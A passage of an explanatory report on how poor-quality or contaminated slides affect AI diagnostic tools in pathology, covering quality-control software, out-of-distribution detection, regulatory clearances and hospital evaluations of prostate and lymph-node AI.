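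Both teams have a commercial interest. Waiv's staff wrote most of the company's paper, which tests its own product. The contact address for SPECTRA belongs to Sophont, a medical AI company that also developed OpenMidnight, one of the seven encoders in the study. Neither paper measures how often a patient's diagnosis changes between scanners at a fixed cut-off. Running the retrained encoders on the Stockholm slides, which exist in five scanned versions, would measure this directly.

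### What colour correction leaves untouched

These methods address differences in how laboratories stain and scan tissue, but none is designed to recognise contaminants. A floater from the water bath is stained on the same slide as the patient's section, so its colours are normally right and normalisation has nothing to correct. Augmentation trains a prostate model to handle prostate tissue in many shades, but the training set still contains hardly any bladder tissue.

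SPECTRA trains the encoder to tell one piece of tissue from another, so a retrained encoder might separate bladder from prostate more clearly. But the pooling network and classifier would still learn only from prostate slides.

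## Can software catch an unsuitable slide before the model is trusted?

Software can check a slide before a diagnostic model analyzes it, or before anyone relies on the model's output. Some checks look for known defects, such as blur and air bubbles. Others estimate how closely the slide resembles those used to train the model, or how uncertain the model's output is.

Checks for known defects are already good enough to help laboratories, although they raise many false alarms on tissue they weren't built for. Checks for unfamiliar slides can detect a slide from the wrong organ, but they also reject many suitable ones. None of the defect checkers described here has a category for foreign tissue, so floaters need a separate detector.

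### Looking for known defects

HistoQC, an open-source tool from 2019, relies on measurements its programmers chose in advance, such as contrast, brightness and edge sharpness. In *Automated quality assessment of large digitised histology cohorts by artificial intelligence*, Haghighat, Browning and colleagues (2022) trained simple classifiers on these measurements and found that the classifiers often confused one fault with another. They mistook the supporting tissue between glands for blur because it has few sharp edges. Because folds are usually dark, they missed pale folds and flagged thick tissue that had no fold. They also mistook dirt and faded stain for blur, which could lead staff to rescan a slide when a new scan wouldn't help.

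The team's own tool, PathProfiler, uses a small neural network instead. It scores every patch for blur, poor staining, folds, other faults such as dirt and ink, and overall usability. A simple formula then turns the average and spread of the patch scores into scores for the whole slide. The developers couldn't use many of the usual augmentations in training, because blurring an image or changing its contrast changes its quality.

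PathProfiler separated usable from unusable prostate slides with an AUC of 0.987, measured against specialist pathologists' judgement. That figure is uncertain because the test probably included only about five unusable slides. The pathologists had found about 12 unusable slides among the 198 they rated, and the test used 40% of the 198. The AUC was lower for the separate focus score (0.826) and staining score (0.751).

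A bigger problem for AI is that PathProfiler was trained to predict which slides pathologists consider usable. In the Cologne stress test, a prostate model missed 5% of tumour patches at a level of blur that pathologists still accepted. A checker that accurately reproduces their judgement would let slides with that much blur through.

Some of the Cologne researchers later built GrandQC, which labels individual pixels. One network finds the tissue, and another sorts it into intact tissue, folds, blur, pen marks, air bubbles or slide edges, and dark spots or foreign objects such as threads. The developers trained the second network on 420 slides and tested it on the 318 that a technician had deliberately damaged. Its Dice score for intact tissue was 0.919 to 0.938, depending on the magnification.

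*GrandQC* compares this with a score of 0.54 that another team reported for HistoQC. The comparison is unfair because HistoQC's score is for finding artefacts, on a different set of 49 slides. Intact tissue is usually easier to find because there is more of it. GrandQC also did better than HistoQC and PathProfiler when all three were compared on the 318 slides. That is better evidence, though all those slides came from one department and GrandQC's developers had prepared them.

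The developers also checked whether GrandQC prevents wrong diagnoses. They ran cancer models on areas of harmless tissue. Artefacts caused false tumour findings in 7 of 33 bowel areas and 18 or 19 of 105 lung areas (the paper's count and percentage don't match). All of these disappeared when GrandQC masked the artefacts.

Masking can't recover a tumour under the artefact, though. The model skips the masked area, so a small cancer there goes unreported. The developers therefore suggest asking a pathologist to look again when a large area has been masked. In a tiny biopsy, even a small masked area could matter.

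*HistoART* (Kahaki, Webber and colleagues, 2025), by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), compared three ways of finding folds, blur, air bubbles, torn tissue, marker and blood. A fine-tuned version of the foundation model UNI told damaged patches from clean ones with an AUC of 0.995. The AUC was 0.977 for a fine-tuned ResNet50, an older network, and 0.940 for a classifier built from hand-chosen measurements.

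The fine-tuned UNI model recognised folds well, with an AUC of 0.998. Agasi and colleagues had found folds hard to detect with a foundation model that was not fine-tuned, so fine-tuning may have helped, but the two teams used different slides.

These results are weak evidence about false alarms on ordinary slides, because more than 90% of the test patches had a defect. The published precision and recall imply that the UNI version wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean patches at its standard cut-off, and the ResNet50 version nearly 40%. If an ordinary slide had 2,000 patches, 40 of them damaged, the UNI version would flag about 39 of the damaged patches and about 175 clean ones. A stricter cut-off would reduce the false alarms but miss more damage.

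The test patches also came from only ten slides, so the AUCs could be quite different on another ten. The paper's tiny margins of error don't reflect this because the calculation treats thousands of similar patches as independent.

### Defect checks in working laboratories

PathProfiler ran live in an Oxford hospital laboratory for three weeks in early 2023. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Based Quality Assessment of Histopathology Whole-Slide Images within a Clinical Workflow*, the software checked 1,254 slides from the prostate, bladder, kidney and related organs and flagged 83, which a specialist pathologist then looked at.

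| Pathologist's verdict | Flagged slides |
|---|---|
| No significant fault | 41 |
| Minor fault | 26 |
| Severe fault, needing action before diagnosis | 16 |

The results depended heavily on the kind of specimen. PathProfiler was trained mostly on prostate biopsies, and 14 of the 26 prostate biopsy slides it flagged had a severe fault. Staff cleaned and rescanned all 26 and replaced some of the coverslips, and every slide looked better afterward. None of the 49 slides it flagged from larger surgical specimens had a severe fault. One kidney slide got the worst possible score twice, although it had nothing worse than a few specks of wax.

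The paper suggests lowering the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.2 or below to avoid needless alarms. That looks risky because the prostate biopsies with severe faults had an average score of 0.2, so a cut-off at that level would probably miss many of them.

The Oxford team didn't count the bad slides that PathProfiler missed, because they didn't want to give busy pathologists more work. The trial therefore shows that software can help staff fix bad scans without an obvious delay, but it doesn't show what share of bad scans the software catches.

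*GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection* describes a trial of GrandQC at a large private laboratory in Coimbra, Portugal. Researchers ran the software overnight on a laptop, outside the live workflow, on all 544 biopsy scans from one day in 2025. The run took under nine hours, and half of the slides took 24 seconds or less each.

GrandQC reported pen marks on 454 (83.5%) of the slides. None of these slides had pen marks, because the laboratory had scanned them before a pathologist could write on them. Some of the false marks were burnt tissue edges, and others were ink that staff had used to mark the surgical margin. Most were tiny, but ignoring those that covered less than 1% of the tissue would still have left 58 slides with a false report.

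That was the only category where the researchers knew the right answer for every slide, so the software's other reports are hard to interpret. GrandQC marked more than 10% of the tissue as defective on 67 slides, a level the team classed as severe, but only one slide in the whole set needed a new scan. Either GrandQC overestimated the damage or the pathologists could read the slides despite it. The laboratory doesn't use diagnostic AI, so nobody knows whether the other 66 slides would have misled a model.

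GrandQC's totals across many slides can still be useful when its result for a single slide is doubtful. Its developers scanned the same slides on two common scanners and found that one produced far more blur. A laboratory could also track the amount of folded tissue from week to week, since a rise might indicate a problem with how the tissue is being cut.

### The product that the FDA cleared in 2026

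In August 2026, the FDA cleared Aperio iQC DX, quality-control software from Leica Biosystems, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). Clearance means the agency found the software substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, in this case Leica's own scanning system. MLO's *Leica Biosystems receives multiple FDA clearances for digital pathology* describes iQC DX as the first AI quality-control software for clinical digital pathology to get this clearance.

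The software reads a copy of each scan and reports whether it has found any of five faults. A technician then accepts or rejects the image. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* gives these results for the larger of the two scanners it works with:

| Fault | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or clipped tissue | 94.8% | 92.7% |
| Striping from the scanner | 99.7% | 99.9% |
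| Out of focus | 93.7% | 98.4% |
| Air bubbles | 93.2% | 97.3% |
| Pen marks | 99.1% | 99.3% |

These are good results from a large test, with between 924 and 2,568 images for each fault. The weakest figure in the document is 84.2% sensitivity, for blur on antibody-stained slides from the smaller scanner.

The list of faults doesn't include contaminants, folds, dust or poor staining, so a slide that passes can still have several of the faults that mislead models. Leica intends the software to work alongside a laboratory's other quality checks, and a technician who took "no artifact detected" to mean "good slide" would be misusing it.

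Faults are also much rarer in practice than in the test, where half of the images in the missing-tissue set had that fault. If 1% of a laboratory's scans had missing or clipped tissue, then in every 1,000 scans the software would catch nine or ten of the ten faulty ones and raise about 72 false alarms. It could still be worth using, since a technician might need only a few seconds to dismiss each false alarm.

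The FDA's document shows that the software finds the faults on its list. It contains no test of whether the software makes a pathologist's or an AI model's diagnoses more accurate.

### Asking whether the slide is unfamiliar

A defect checker can find only the faults it was built for. A more general approach is to measure how much a new slide differs from the training slides. In *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a system, called TRUECAM, around models that distinguish two common types of lung cancer.

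The simplest warning sign is the model's own lack of confidence. For each patch, the software takes the probability of the likelier cancer type, averages these probabilities, and subtracts the result from 1:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_k\, p_k(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is patch $i$, $p_k(x_i)$ is the probability of cancer type $k$ for that patch, and $N$ is the number of patches. If the highest probabilities for three patches are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the score is 0.10. With two types, the score can't exceed 0.5, which it reaches only if the model gives both types equal probability on every patch.

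An ordinary network can be very confident about something it has never seen, which would keep this score low. TRUECAM therefore trains the model to give clearly different images clearly different feature vectors, and to become less certain as a vector gets further from the training examples. It also discards patches that don't help tell the two cancers apart. These made up two-thirds of the main model's training patches.

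The team then mixed lung slides with slides of other cancers from 631 patients. The ordinary network's confidence was useful for spotting the other cancers, with an AUC of 0.876, but TRUECAM did better, with an AUC of 0.949.

But catching 99% of the non-lung cases meant rejecting 39% of the lung cases too. If a laboratory sent 10,000 slides to a lung model, ten of them from the wrong organ by mistake, the software at that setting would probably catch all ten but also reject about 3,900 good slides. For this mistake, checking the organ in the laboratory's records would take far less work.

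These figures come from a model built on Inception-v3, a conventional network. Zhang and colleagues also tried TRUECAM with foundation models, choosing settings that rejected 20% of valid cases with UNI and 13% with CONCH. A laboratory would still have to read many cases without the model's help.

### Letting the model decline to answer

TRUECAM also uses conformal prediction, a method for deciding when a model should give no answer. The developers set aside some slides with known diagnoses, look at the probability the model gave each correct diagnosis, and choose a cut-off that 95% of those probabilities reach. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis whose probability reaches the cut-off.

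Suppose the cut-off is 0.30, so the list includes only diagnoses with probabilities above that. If a patient's two possible diagnoses have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, the list contains only the first. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, it contains both, and a pathologist has to decide between them. Over many patients, the list should include the right diagnosis about 95% of the time.

With the Inception-v3 model, this cut the average number of wrong diagnoses from 14 to fewer than 4, but left about 15 patients without a definite answer. In an earlier study of prostate biopsies, *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence*, errors in 794 predictions similarly fell from 14 to 1, but the software flagged 175 predictions as unreliable. Presumably 13 of these were the avoided errors, so the method withheld about 12 correct answers for every wrong one.

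The 95% guarantee holds only if new patients resemble those used to set the cut-off. When half of the patients in the TRUECAM test had a cancer from outside the lung and the software did not screen them out, the list contained the right diagnosis only 48% of the time. This was close to the highest possible rate, because the list could not include "not lung cancer". TRUECAM partly makes up for foreign slides that get past its screening by giving no answer more often.

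None of this was designed to catch floaters, and TRUECAM would probably miss most of them. In the main test, it scored each case using only the 200 patches that looked most familiar. That makes sense for detecting a case from the wrong organ, because even its most familiar patches look odd. But on a lung slide with a small piece of bladder, nearly all of those 200 patches would be lung, and the slide would pass.

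The step that discards unhelpful patches might remove some foreign tissue by chance. But it would keep any foreign patch that the model confidently classified as one of the two cancers, and those patches are the most likely to change the diagnosis. These are predictions from the design, because Zhang and colleagues tested whole slides of other cancers, not lung slides with foreign fragments.

### Finding foreign tissue

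A floater is usually sharp, flat and well stained, so a good defect checker *should* pass it. Some category names can mislead. HistoART's "blood contamination" class, for example, covers blood on the slide regardless of whose it is.

That class could still help with loose blood in placentas. HistoART's UNI version distinguished blood from clean tissue almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9996. But a detector that only recognises blood would also flag real clots, so developers would need to train it on examples of both loose blood and real clots.

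For other predictable contaminants, such as bowel or skin in a prostate biopsy, developers could train a detector on a short list of tissues. For accidental floaters, Irmakci and colleagues at Northwestern object that a screening model would have to recognize every tissue that might turn up. Such a model could presumably make the diagnosis too, which would make the single-organ model unnecessary.

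This objection has become weaker. A screener for a prostate model only has to detect that the fragment isn't prostate, much as someone can tell that a sentence isn't French without knowing what language it is. It doesn't have to identify bladder or diagnose anything in it. TRUECAM's model was trained only on lung slides, and it still separated other cancers from lung cancer fairly well.

A developer could also use a current foundation model to compare each patch with a reference collection of prostate tissue, and a separate prostate classifier to make the diagnosis. A single model no longer has to both recognize a wide range of tissue and make a specific diagnosis.

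A screener that looks for tissue from the wrong organ would miss a piece of one man's prostate cancer that landed on another man's prostate biopsy, because both tissues come from the prostate. No amount of knowledge about tissue would remove this limit.

Even a good detector would raise many false alarms, because most slides are clean. To use hypothetical figures, suppose a laboratory checks 10,000 slides, 3% of them contaminated, with a detector that has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The detector would flag 270 contaminated slides and 485 clean ones.

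| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated (300) | 270 | 30 |
| Clean (9,700) | 485 | 9,215 |

Only 270 of the 755 alarms, or 36%, would be real. With 99% specificity, there would be 97 false alarms and 74% of the alarms would be real.

Reaching even 95% is hard because the detector has to judge every patch. If a slide has 2,000 patches and a single false alarm is enough to flag it, the detector can wrongly flag only about one clean patch in 39,000, assuming the errors are independent. Requiring a cluster of suspicious patches would help. An average floater covers about 20 patches, so a detector could ignore clusters of fewer than five and still find most floaters. But it would miss the smallest fragments, and one foreign patch per 100 was enough to cause errors in three of the four Northwestern models.

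Checking 755 alarms at 30 seconds each would take someone a little over six hours per 10,000 slides, which a large laboratory could manage. But most contaminants are harmless. By the earlier rough estimate, floaters would add about three false cancer alarms per 1,000 cancer-free biopsies, even if every floater were as harmful as the bladder tissue. This detector would raise about 49 false alarms of its own on the same biopsies, and people who keep finding nothing may stop looking carefully.

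It might be better to rerun the diagnostic model without the suspicious patches and alert someone only if the answer changes. In the Northwestern experiment, adding 10% bladder tissue changed the answer for roughly one in ten of the cancer-free biopsies that the model had got right. At that rate, about 27 of the 270 detected contaminants would trigger an alarm. Removing a few normal patches from a clean slide should rarely change the answer, so most of the 485 false alarms would disappear.

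The software should never delete flagged patches and report the new result without disclosing the deletion. A rare tumour can look as unfamiliar as a floater, and it may be the most important thing on the slide. If removing a fragment changes the result from "cancer" to "no cancer", a pathologist has to decide whether the fragment belongs to the patient.

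## Where do clinical workflows place the pathologist?

The workflow determines whether a pathologist judges a suspicious fragment, because it sets when the software shows its result and which slides someone still reads. Software can check a finished diagnosis, show its result while the pathologist reads the slide, sort the day's slides, clear those it classifies as negative, or issue reports on its own.

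Two prostate biopsies show how much the pathologist's place in the workflow matters. The first is benign, but a stray fragment of bladder tumour has contaminated the slide, and the model reports cancer. The second contains a small cancer, but the stain is so pale that the model reports nothing suspicious.

### When a pathologist reads every slide

In a second read, the pathologist examines the whole slide and decides on a diagnosis before opening the AI result. If the software flags a slide that the pathologist called benign, they look again. With the contaminated biopsy, the flag would probably lead them to the floater, and they would have a good chance of recognising it. Checking would take a few minutes, or perhaps an extra stain. It would be worse if the pathologist had already mistaken the floater for cancer, because the software would also flag the slide and nobody would have a reason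 to look again.

Whether the pale cancer is caught depends almost entirely on the pathologist's first reading. A pathologist who found the cancer probably won't abandon the diagnosis just because the software found nothing. If they missed it, the software won't prompt them to look again.

In a concurrent read, the AI result is available from the start. The pathologist still looks at both slides and can catch both errors, but "not suspicious" may already be on the screen when they first see the pale cancer. This raises the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice over one's own correct judgement. The hospital also loses a useful record of what the pathologist would have said unaided.

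Software can also move suspicious slides to the top of the worklist, or order antibody stains for them before a pathologist looks at them. The contaminated biopsy would come up early, perhaps with an antibody stain on a fresh section that might not include the floater. The pale cancer would drop to the bottom of the list with no extra stain. A pathologist would still read it, but later, and perhaps less carefully if the slides at the bottom are nearly always benign.

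### When software clears slides or reports alone

A laboratory could save more time by letting software clear the slides it classifies as negative, so that pathologists read only the flagged ones. A pathologist would still see the contaminated biopsy but not the pale cancer. Nobody in the laboratory would notice that mistake, and the first sign might be a blood test or an MRI scan that didn't fit the report. A cancer would be missed in the same way if a floater drew the model's attention away from it.

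Under this arrangement, pathologists review false alarms but not missed cancers. MSIntuit, the bowel cancer tool, carries a similar risk because it rules out patients who supposedly don't need a laboratory test.

If software issued the diagnosis alone, both errors would go into the patients' reports unchecked. Doctors planning treatment might notice that a report didn't fit the other results, but they couldn't tell from its text that the cancer cells came from someone else's bladder.

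According to AuntMinnieEurope's *What does it take to implement AI into prostate MRI workflow?*, researchers who compared similar arrangements for prostate MRI recommend more review as the AI does more by itself.

### What the FDA authorised

In September 2021, the FDA authorised Paige Prostate and created a new device class for it. The agency's decision summary, reproduced by the medical-device consultancy Innolitics, limits the product to HE-stained needle biopsies of the prostate. The laboratory must scan the slides on a Philips Ultra Fast Scanner and view them in Paige's FullFocus software. The pathologist must review the whole slide before opening the result. If Paige Prostate classifies the slide as suspicious, it marks the most suspicious point.

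The FDA allows only adjunctive use, in which the AI result is an aid and the pathologist makes the diagnosis. The pathologist still has to do everything they would do without the software, including ordering extra stains or asking a colleague when in doubt.

If a contaminated slide also contains a small real cancer, software that makes a single mark might place it on the floater. A pathologist who rightly dismissed the floater could then wrongly dismiss the whole alarm. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mistake in a study, where the software correctly called a slide suspicious but marked a harmless spot, and a pathologist then changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign. The version that British hospitals use also highlights every suspicious area, which should reduce this risk.

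Paige's own tests show that bad slides affect the product. In the accuracy test, the product wrongly flagged 25 of 417 benign slides. The FDA summary attributes these errors to blur from uneven tissue thickness, pen marks and other artefacts. The false-positive rate was 3.3% for slides from the US hospital where Paige developed the software and 8.1% for slides from 217 outside sites. The outside slides also came from a wider range of patients, so slide preparation may not explain the whole difference.

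Rescanning a slide could alone change the AI's answer. Paige scanned 36 benign slides on three scanners of the same model, each with its own operator. The AI raised a false alarm on six of the slides with at least one scanner, and the published totals imply that it did so with all three scanners for none of them. It classified the 35 cancer slides in this test correctly every time.

The FDA also considered a study in which 16 pathologists read 527 slides, first without the software and then with it. The share of cancer slides that they called cancer or set aside for more tests rose from 89.5% to 96.8%. But a pathologist had first removed any slide with blur, folds or other artefacts that made the tissue hard to interpret. The study is good evidence that a second read with the software helps on slides of decent quality, but it didn't include poor ones.

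An official quoted by the FDA said the software could "ultimately save lives". According to the decision summary, however, the benefit per patient is expected to be substantially smaller than the study's 7.3 points, because patients usually have 12 to 14 biopsies, often with cancer in several, and pathologists in ordinary practice can order more tests.

### The US rule and later products

eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology* gives the rule for this class as it stood in June 2026. The label must name the specimen type and the scanners, limit the product to adjunctive use, and tell users to do their complete normal review of the slide. The labelling must also describe situations in which the software may fail, with poor image quality as an example. No product in this class can therefore carry a US label for diagnosing slides without a pathologist.

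The rule requires developers to train on slides with different kinds of fixation and processing, and to test the software across scanners and sites. It doesn't mention foreign tissue, but it requires tests to cover the whole range of challenging cases users are likely to meet, and a regulator could reasonably count contaminants among those cases.

By June 2026, the class had only two products, according to Innolitics' *QPN · Software Algorithm Device To Assist Users In Digital Pathology*. The FDA cleared the second, Ibex's Galen Second Read, in January 2025. CAP Today's *FDA clears Ibex Prostate Detect* (2025) describes what appears to be the same product under another name. The product gives alerts for single slides and whole cases, and shows a heat map.

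Other products estimate how a cancer is likely to progress. Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab* lists ArteraAI Prostate, which the FDA authorised under a separate rule in July 2025. The FDA cleared ArteraAI Breast in May 2026. A pathologist can look at a fragment and reject it as foreign, but can't tell by looking whether an estimate of a patient's future risk is correct. For these products, checking the slide beforehand probably protects patients better than reviewing the estimate afterwards.

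### A hospital's safety case in England

Jia and colleagues write that the British and European marks for Paige's cancer detector cover both second and concurrent reads, which gives hospitals more choice about when to show the pathologist its result. Paige also had British and European marks for its grading software, which the FDA had not approved when they wrote. A hospital that let the detector report without a pathologist would be going beyond both approved uses.

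The National Health Service (NHS) in England also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Jia and colleagues wrote one for the use of the Paige software in a hospital. They mapped the workflow, listed what could go wrong, estimated each risk, and set out the measures that control it.

They identified eight hazards, including missed cancers, false alarms and late results. Their table lists out-of-focus slides as a possible cause of missed cancers. The controls are the maker's testing, staff training, antibody stains, and the instruction that the pathologist makes the final decision. The team rated the software's misses as unlikely but potentially very serious, and accepted the overall risk. It based these ratings on its experience with the system, not on a count of errors. The table doesn't mention foreign tissue.

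The workflow has a good safeguard against slides from the wrong organ. The laboratory's records system uses specimen and stain codes to select HE-stained prostate biopsies and sends only those to the software. But this check can't detect a fragment of bladder on a genuine prostate slide.

How the hospital cuts biopsies gives some protection against floaters. Technicians take sections at three depths from each block and put them on two slides, so a pathologist can check whether a suspicious fragment is on both slides without asking for a fresh section. The comparison wouldn't help much with the pale cancer if the same weak batch of dye had affected both slides.

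Professional guidance was still developing when Jia and colleagues wrote in 2025. The Royal College of Pathologists in the UK had said it intended to produce detailed guidelines for evaluating and deploying AI, and the College of American Pathologists had developed provisional ones.

### ARTICULATE PRO: the NHS evaluation

Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, followed 1,613 prostate biopsy cases at three NHS hospitals over about two years from June 2022. Specialist pathologists reported 1,049 of them with Paige's software. The study, called ARTICULATE PRO, had four phases:

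1. Pathologists worked without AI, to give a baseline.
2. They tried the software as a second reader in a small pilot.
3. They recorded a diagnosis for each case, opened the AI result, and resolved important disagreements with antibody stains or a colleague's opinion.
4. They worked with the AI result available throughout.

Phase 3 gives the clearest evidence of what the software changed, because the pathologists made their first diagnosis before seeing its results. At two hospitals, the final report differed from the first diagnosis in 21 of 386 cases (5.4%). Nineteen of these changes were to the tumour's grade. Specialists at the hospitals judged that five of the 21 changes could have affected the patient's treatment or follow-up.

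One case in which the diagnosis changed after AI review shows how a second read can alter the first. A pathologist had seen a tiny suspicious area, thought it was probably benign, and considered ordering an antibody stain. Knowing that the AI would check the slide next, they recorded it as benign and waited. The software flagged the area, and the extra stain led to a diagnosis of low-grade cancer. The change is credited to the software, but Browning and colleagues acknowledge that the pathologist would have ordered the stain anyway without AI, and so might well have found the cancer unaided. If the slide had been pale, the software might not have flagged the area, and waiting for it would have been a mistake.

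The third hospital stopped phase 3 after 11 cases because the data entry and compulsory checks took too long. At the other two, the rules required a check in 142 of the 386 cases, or about seven checks for every report that changed. Some of this work was for research and wouldn't be needed in ordinary practice. Even so, the arrangement that best protects the pathologist's independent judgement was the hardest to sustain.

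Phase 4 was faster in some places and used fewer antibody stains everywhere.

| Compared with the baseline | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with antibody stains, before | 38.9% | 25.7% | 40.0% |
| Cases with antibody stains, with AI | 24.1% | 14.0% | 20.7% |
| Change in average time to a report | 30 hours shorter | 6 hours longer (not significant) | 29 hours shorter (not significant) |

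The study compared two periods, not randomly chosen groups, so other changes could have contributed to the fall in antibody stains. But the fall occurred at all three hospitals and remained after the team adjusted for the mix of diagnoses.

Using fewer stains saves money and time, but it leaves fewer fresh sections that could reveal a floater. The study didn't measure whether pathologists lost any such clues.

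### How the study handled bad slides

When an image was too poor, staff rescanned the slide, and the study's rules allowed them to exclude the case for poor image quality only if rescanning didn't solve the problem. They excluded 47 of 1,660 cases (2.8%), 14 of them because of problems with the AI platform, such as missing slides. Most of the rest were duplicate records, test cases or cases outside the study. Poor image quality was not a main reason for exclusion, so rescanning seems to have fixed most bad scans.

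The hospitals didn't systematically record scanning failures, so nobody knows how many rescans staff did. The published accuracy was measured after staff had fixed the problems they noticed, so it could be lower in a laboratory that rescans less readily.

The study didn't report contaminants separately either. If about 3% of slides contain one, as the surveys suggest, then roughly 250 of the 8,500 or so slides that pathologists read with AI would have had one. Most were probably harmless, but the results can't show whether any misled the software or a pathologist.

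Pathologists overruled many false alarms. In phases 3 and 4 together, the software flagged 35 of the 192 cases that pathologists ultimately diagnosed as benign. This suggests they might also overrule a false alarm on a contaminated biopsy, although the paper doesn't say how many of the 35 alarms came from artefacts or foreign tissue.

More seriously, the study judged the software against the final report, which the pathologist had written with the software's help. A case would count as a correct detection if both mistook a floater for cancer, and as correctly benign if both missed the pale cancer. This limits the safety claim in the title of the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026). The results support using this software alongside specialists who read every slide, but they can't show how often the software and the specialist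 were wrong together.

The proportions of benign and malignant diagnoses were similar before and after the hospitals introduced AI. Comparing them is a useful check for a large problem, but an error affecting one patient in several hundred would hardly change the proportions.

Paige helped design the study and prepare the paper, and one of its employees was a co-author. The company didn't take part in the analysis.

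### What if the software had cleared the negative cases?

The results also allow a rough test of letting software clear negative cases. In phases 3 and 4, it found nothing suspicious in 174 of 990 cases. In the final reports, 17 of these were not benign. Two were cancers, and 15 had small suspicious areas that pathologists could neither call cancer nor dismiss. Paige hadn't trained the software to recognise such areas as a separate category, and pathologists often disagree about them.

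Clearing these cases unread would have cut pathologists' work by 18%, but would have missed two cancers and 15 warnings. Most patients at these hospitals had cancer, so a clinic with more benign biopsies would save more time, and a smaller share of its cleared cases would probably contain missed findings.

In the survey at the end of the study, the eight pathologists who replied ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the software's most useful function. All eight were confident that a case with no flags would usually be benign. In phase 4, 95% of unflagged cases were benign, but in phase 3 only 80% were. Browning and colleagues advise pathologists to keep examining all the tissue, whatever the software reports.

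### CONFIDENT-B: lymph nodes in Utrecht

University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands tested AI on sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes that breast cancer is likely to reach. Pathologists normally order antibody stains when they see no cancer on the HE slide, in case they have missed a small deposit. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (2024) explains that the trial aimed to reduce the number of these stains without making diagnosis less safe. ISRCTN, a registry of clinical studies, lists the trial as a non-randomised comparison of AI-assisted reading with standard care at one hospital.

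Targeted Oncology's *Less Money and Time for Sentinel Lymph Node Detection With AI* reports that the use of antibody stains fell by 32% in nodes that contained cancer. The true reduction could be anywhere from 12% to 65%. Stain use probably fell because the software pointed out small deposits that pathologists could then confirm by eye. Inside Precision Medicine's *AI Boosts Positive Lymph Node Detection in Breast Cancer* reports a saving of about €3,000.

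Skipping the antibody stain is fairly safe when a pathologist has already confirmed the cancer. A hospital that still uses the antibody stain on nodes that look negative also has some protection against missing a badly stained cancer, because the antibody stain doesn't depend on the quality of the first stain. It would lose that protection if it let a negative AI result replace the antibody stain.

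A cancerous floater could still cause a false diagnosis. The software would flag real cancer cells, and a pathologist could confirm that they were cancer without realising that they came from another patient. The pathologist would have to consider whose cells they were without help from the software.

### Testing the software locally

Regulators approve a product before a particular hospital runs it on its own slides. At the hospital that Jia and colleagues studied, the software had to pass internal validation, then review by the pathology department and by the wider NHS organisation.

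All 11 pathologists in ARTICULATE PRO trained on about 20 cases, including difficult diagnoses and examples of the software's output. They then used the software as a second reader before moving on to concurrent reading. Other hospitals could copy this order, because it lets them compare the software with independent diagnoses while they are still deciding how far to trust it. They could also add contaminated, folded and pale slides to the training cases, so that pathologists see how these slides affect the software's output.

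The hospitals couldn't tune the software to their own slides, because Paige fixes the model and its cut-off for each release and every site gets the same version. If a new scanner shifts the scores, a hospital can't move the cut-off to compensate.

### After a new scanner or batch of stain

An AI tool's validation may no longer hold after a change in equipment. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* lists such changes, along with software updates and changes in the patients, as reasons to keep checking AI tools. It was written for radiology, but the earlier results on scanners show that the same applies to pathology.

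For a new scanner, the simplest test is still to compare the model's answers on the same slides from both machines. The set should include benign slides and very small cancers, since a large, obvious tumour will probably be flagged either way. Sixty slides with no changes would be encouraging, but the true rate of changes could still be as high as 5%. (The usual rule of thumb for the upper limit is three divided by the number of slides.)

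A new batch of stain needs a different test, because the laboratory cannot stain the same section again from scratch. It can cut neighbouring sections from the same blocks, stain one set with the old batch and one with the new, and scan both on the same machine. Neighbouring sections differ slightly, so a few of the AI tool's answers may change for that reason alone. Comparing the first set with a third, also stained with the old batch, would show how many.

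Laboratories can also track how often the software flags benign cases, but this reveals problems slowly. Hospital A handles about 1,000 prostate biopsy cases a year. At the phase 4 rates, about 16 cases a month would be benign, and the software would wrongly flag one or two of them. If a new scanner doubled the error rate, the count would rise to three or four, which could easily happen by chance. Counting individual slides or combining several months gives more data, but directly comparing the same slides can find the problem before patients are affected.

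A rise in missed cancers is even harder to spot from routine counts. In a concurrent read, the pathologist may accept the AI's incorrect negative result, so the records show no disagreement. A hospital could ask pathologists to read a random sample of cases before seeing the AI result. This would restore some of the independent evidence from phase 3 without requiring a separate first read of every case.

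If the checks fail, the safest response is to turn the software off until the laboratory has found the cause. Jia and colleagues rated the harm from a late or missing AI result as negligible, because pathologists can report without it. The harm will remain negligible only if hospitals keep enough pathologists to read every slide unaided.

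## Does a pathologist's review catch the errors that bad slides cause?

A pathologist who reads the slide probably catches many of the false alarms that bad slides cause, but fewer of the missed cancers. No study appears to have tested this with foreign tissue, so the evidence comes from experiments in which the AI was wrong for other reasons. In the two experiments that give enough detail, the pathologists and the AI mostly failed on the same difficult slides.

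### The argument for oversight

The argument has three premises:

1. Models fail unpredictably on material unlike their training slides.
2. Pathologists learn to recognise such material.
3. Pathologists make different mistakes from the model, so they will catch most of the model's.

The experiments with bladder tissue, blur and new scanners support the claim about models well. The claim about training is plausible for foreign tissue, although nobody has counted how many contaminants qualified pathologists miss. The training claim is weaker for a scanner that shifts the model's scores, because the image looks normal. A July 2026 commentary in The Pathologist lists questions that pathologists should ask about an AI result. They can answer one of these, "Is the model evaluating the correct tissue?", only by looking at the slide themselves.

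The claim that the mistakes differ matters most, and it has the weakest support.

### Why shared mistakes matter

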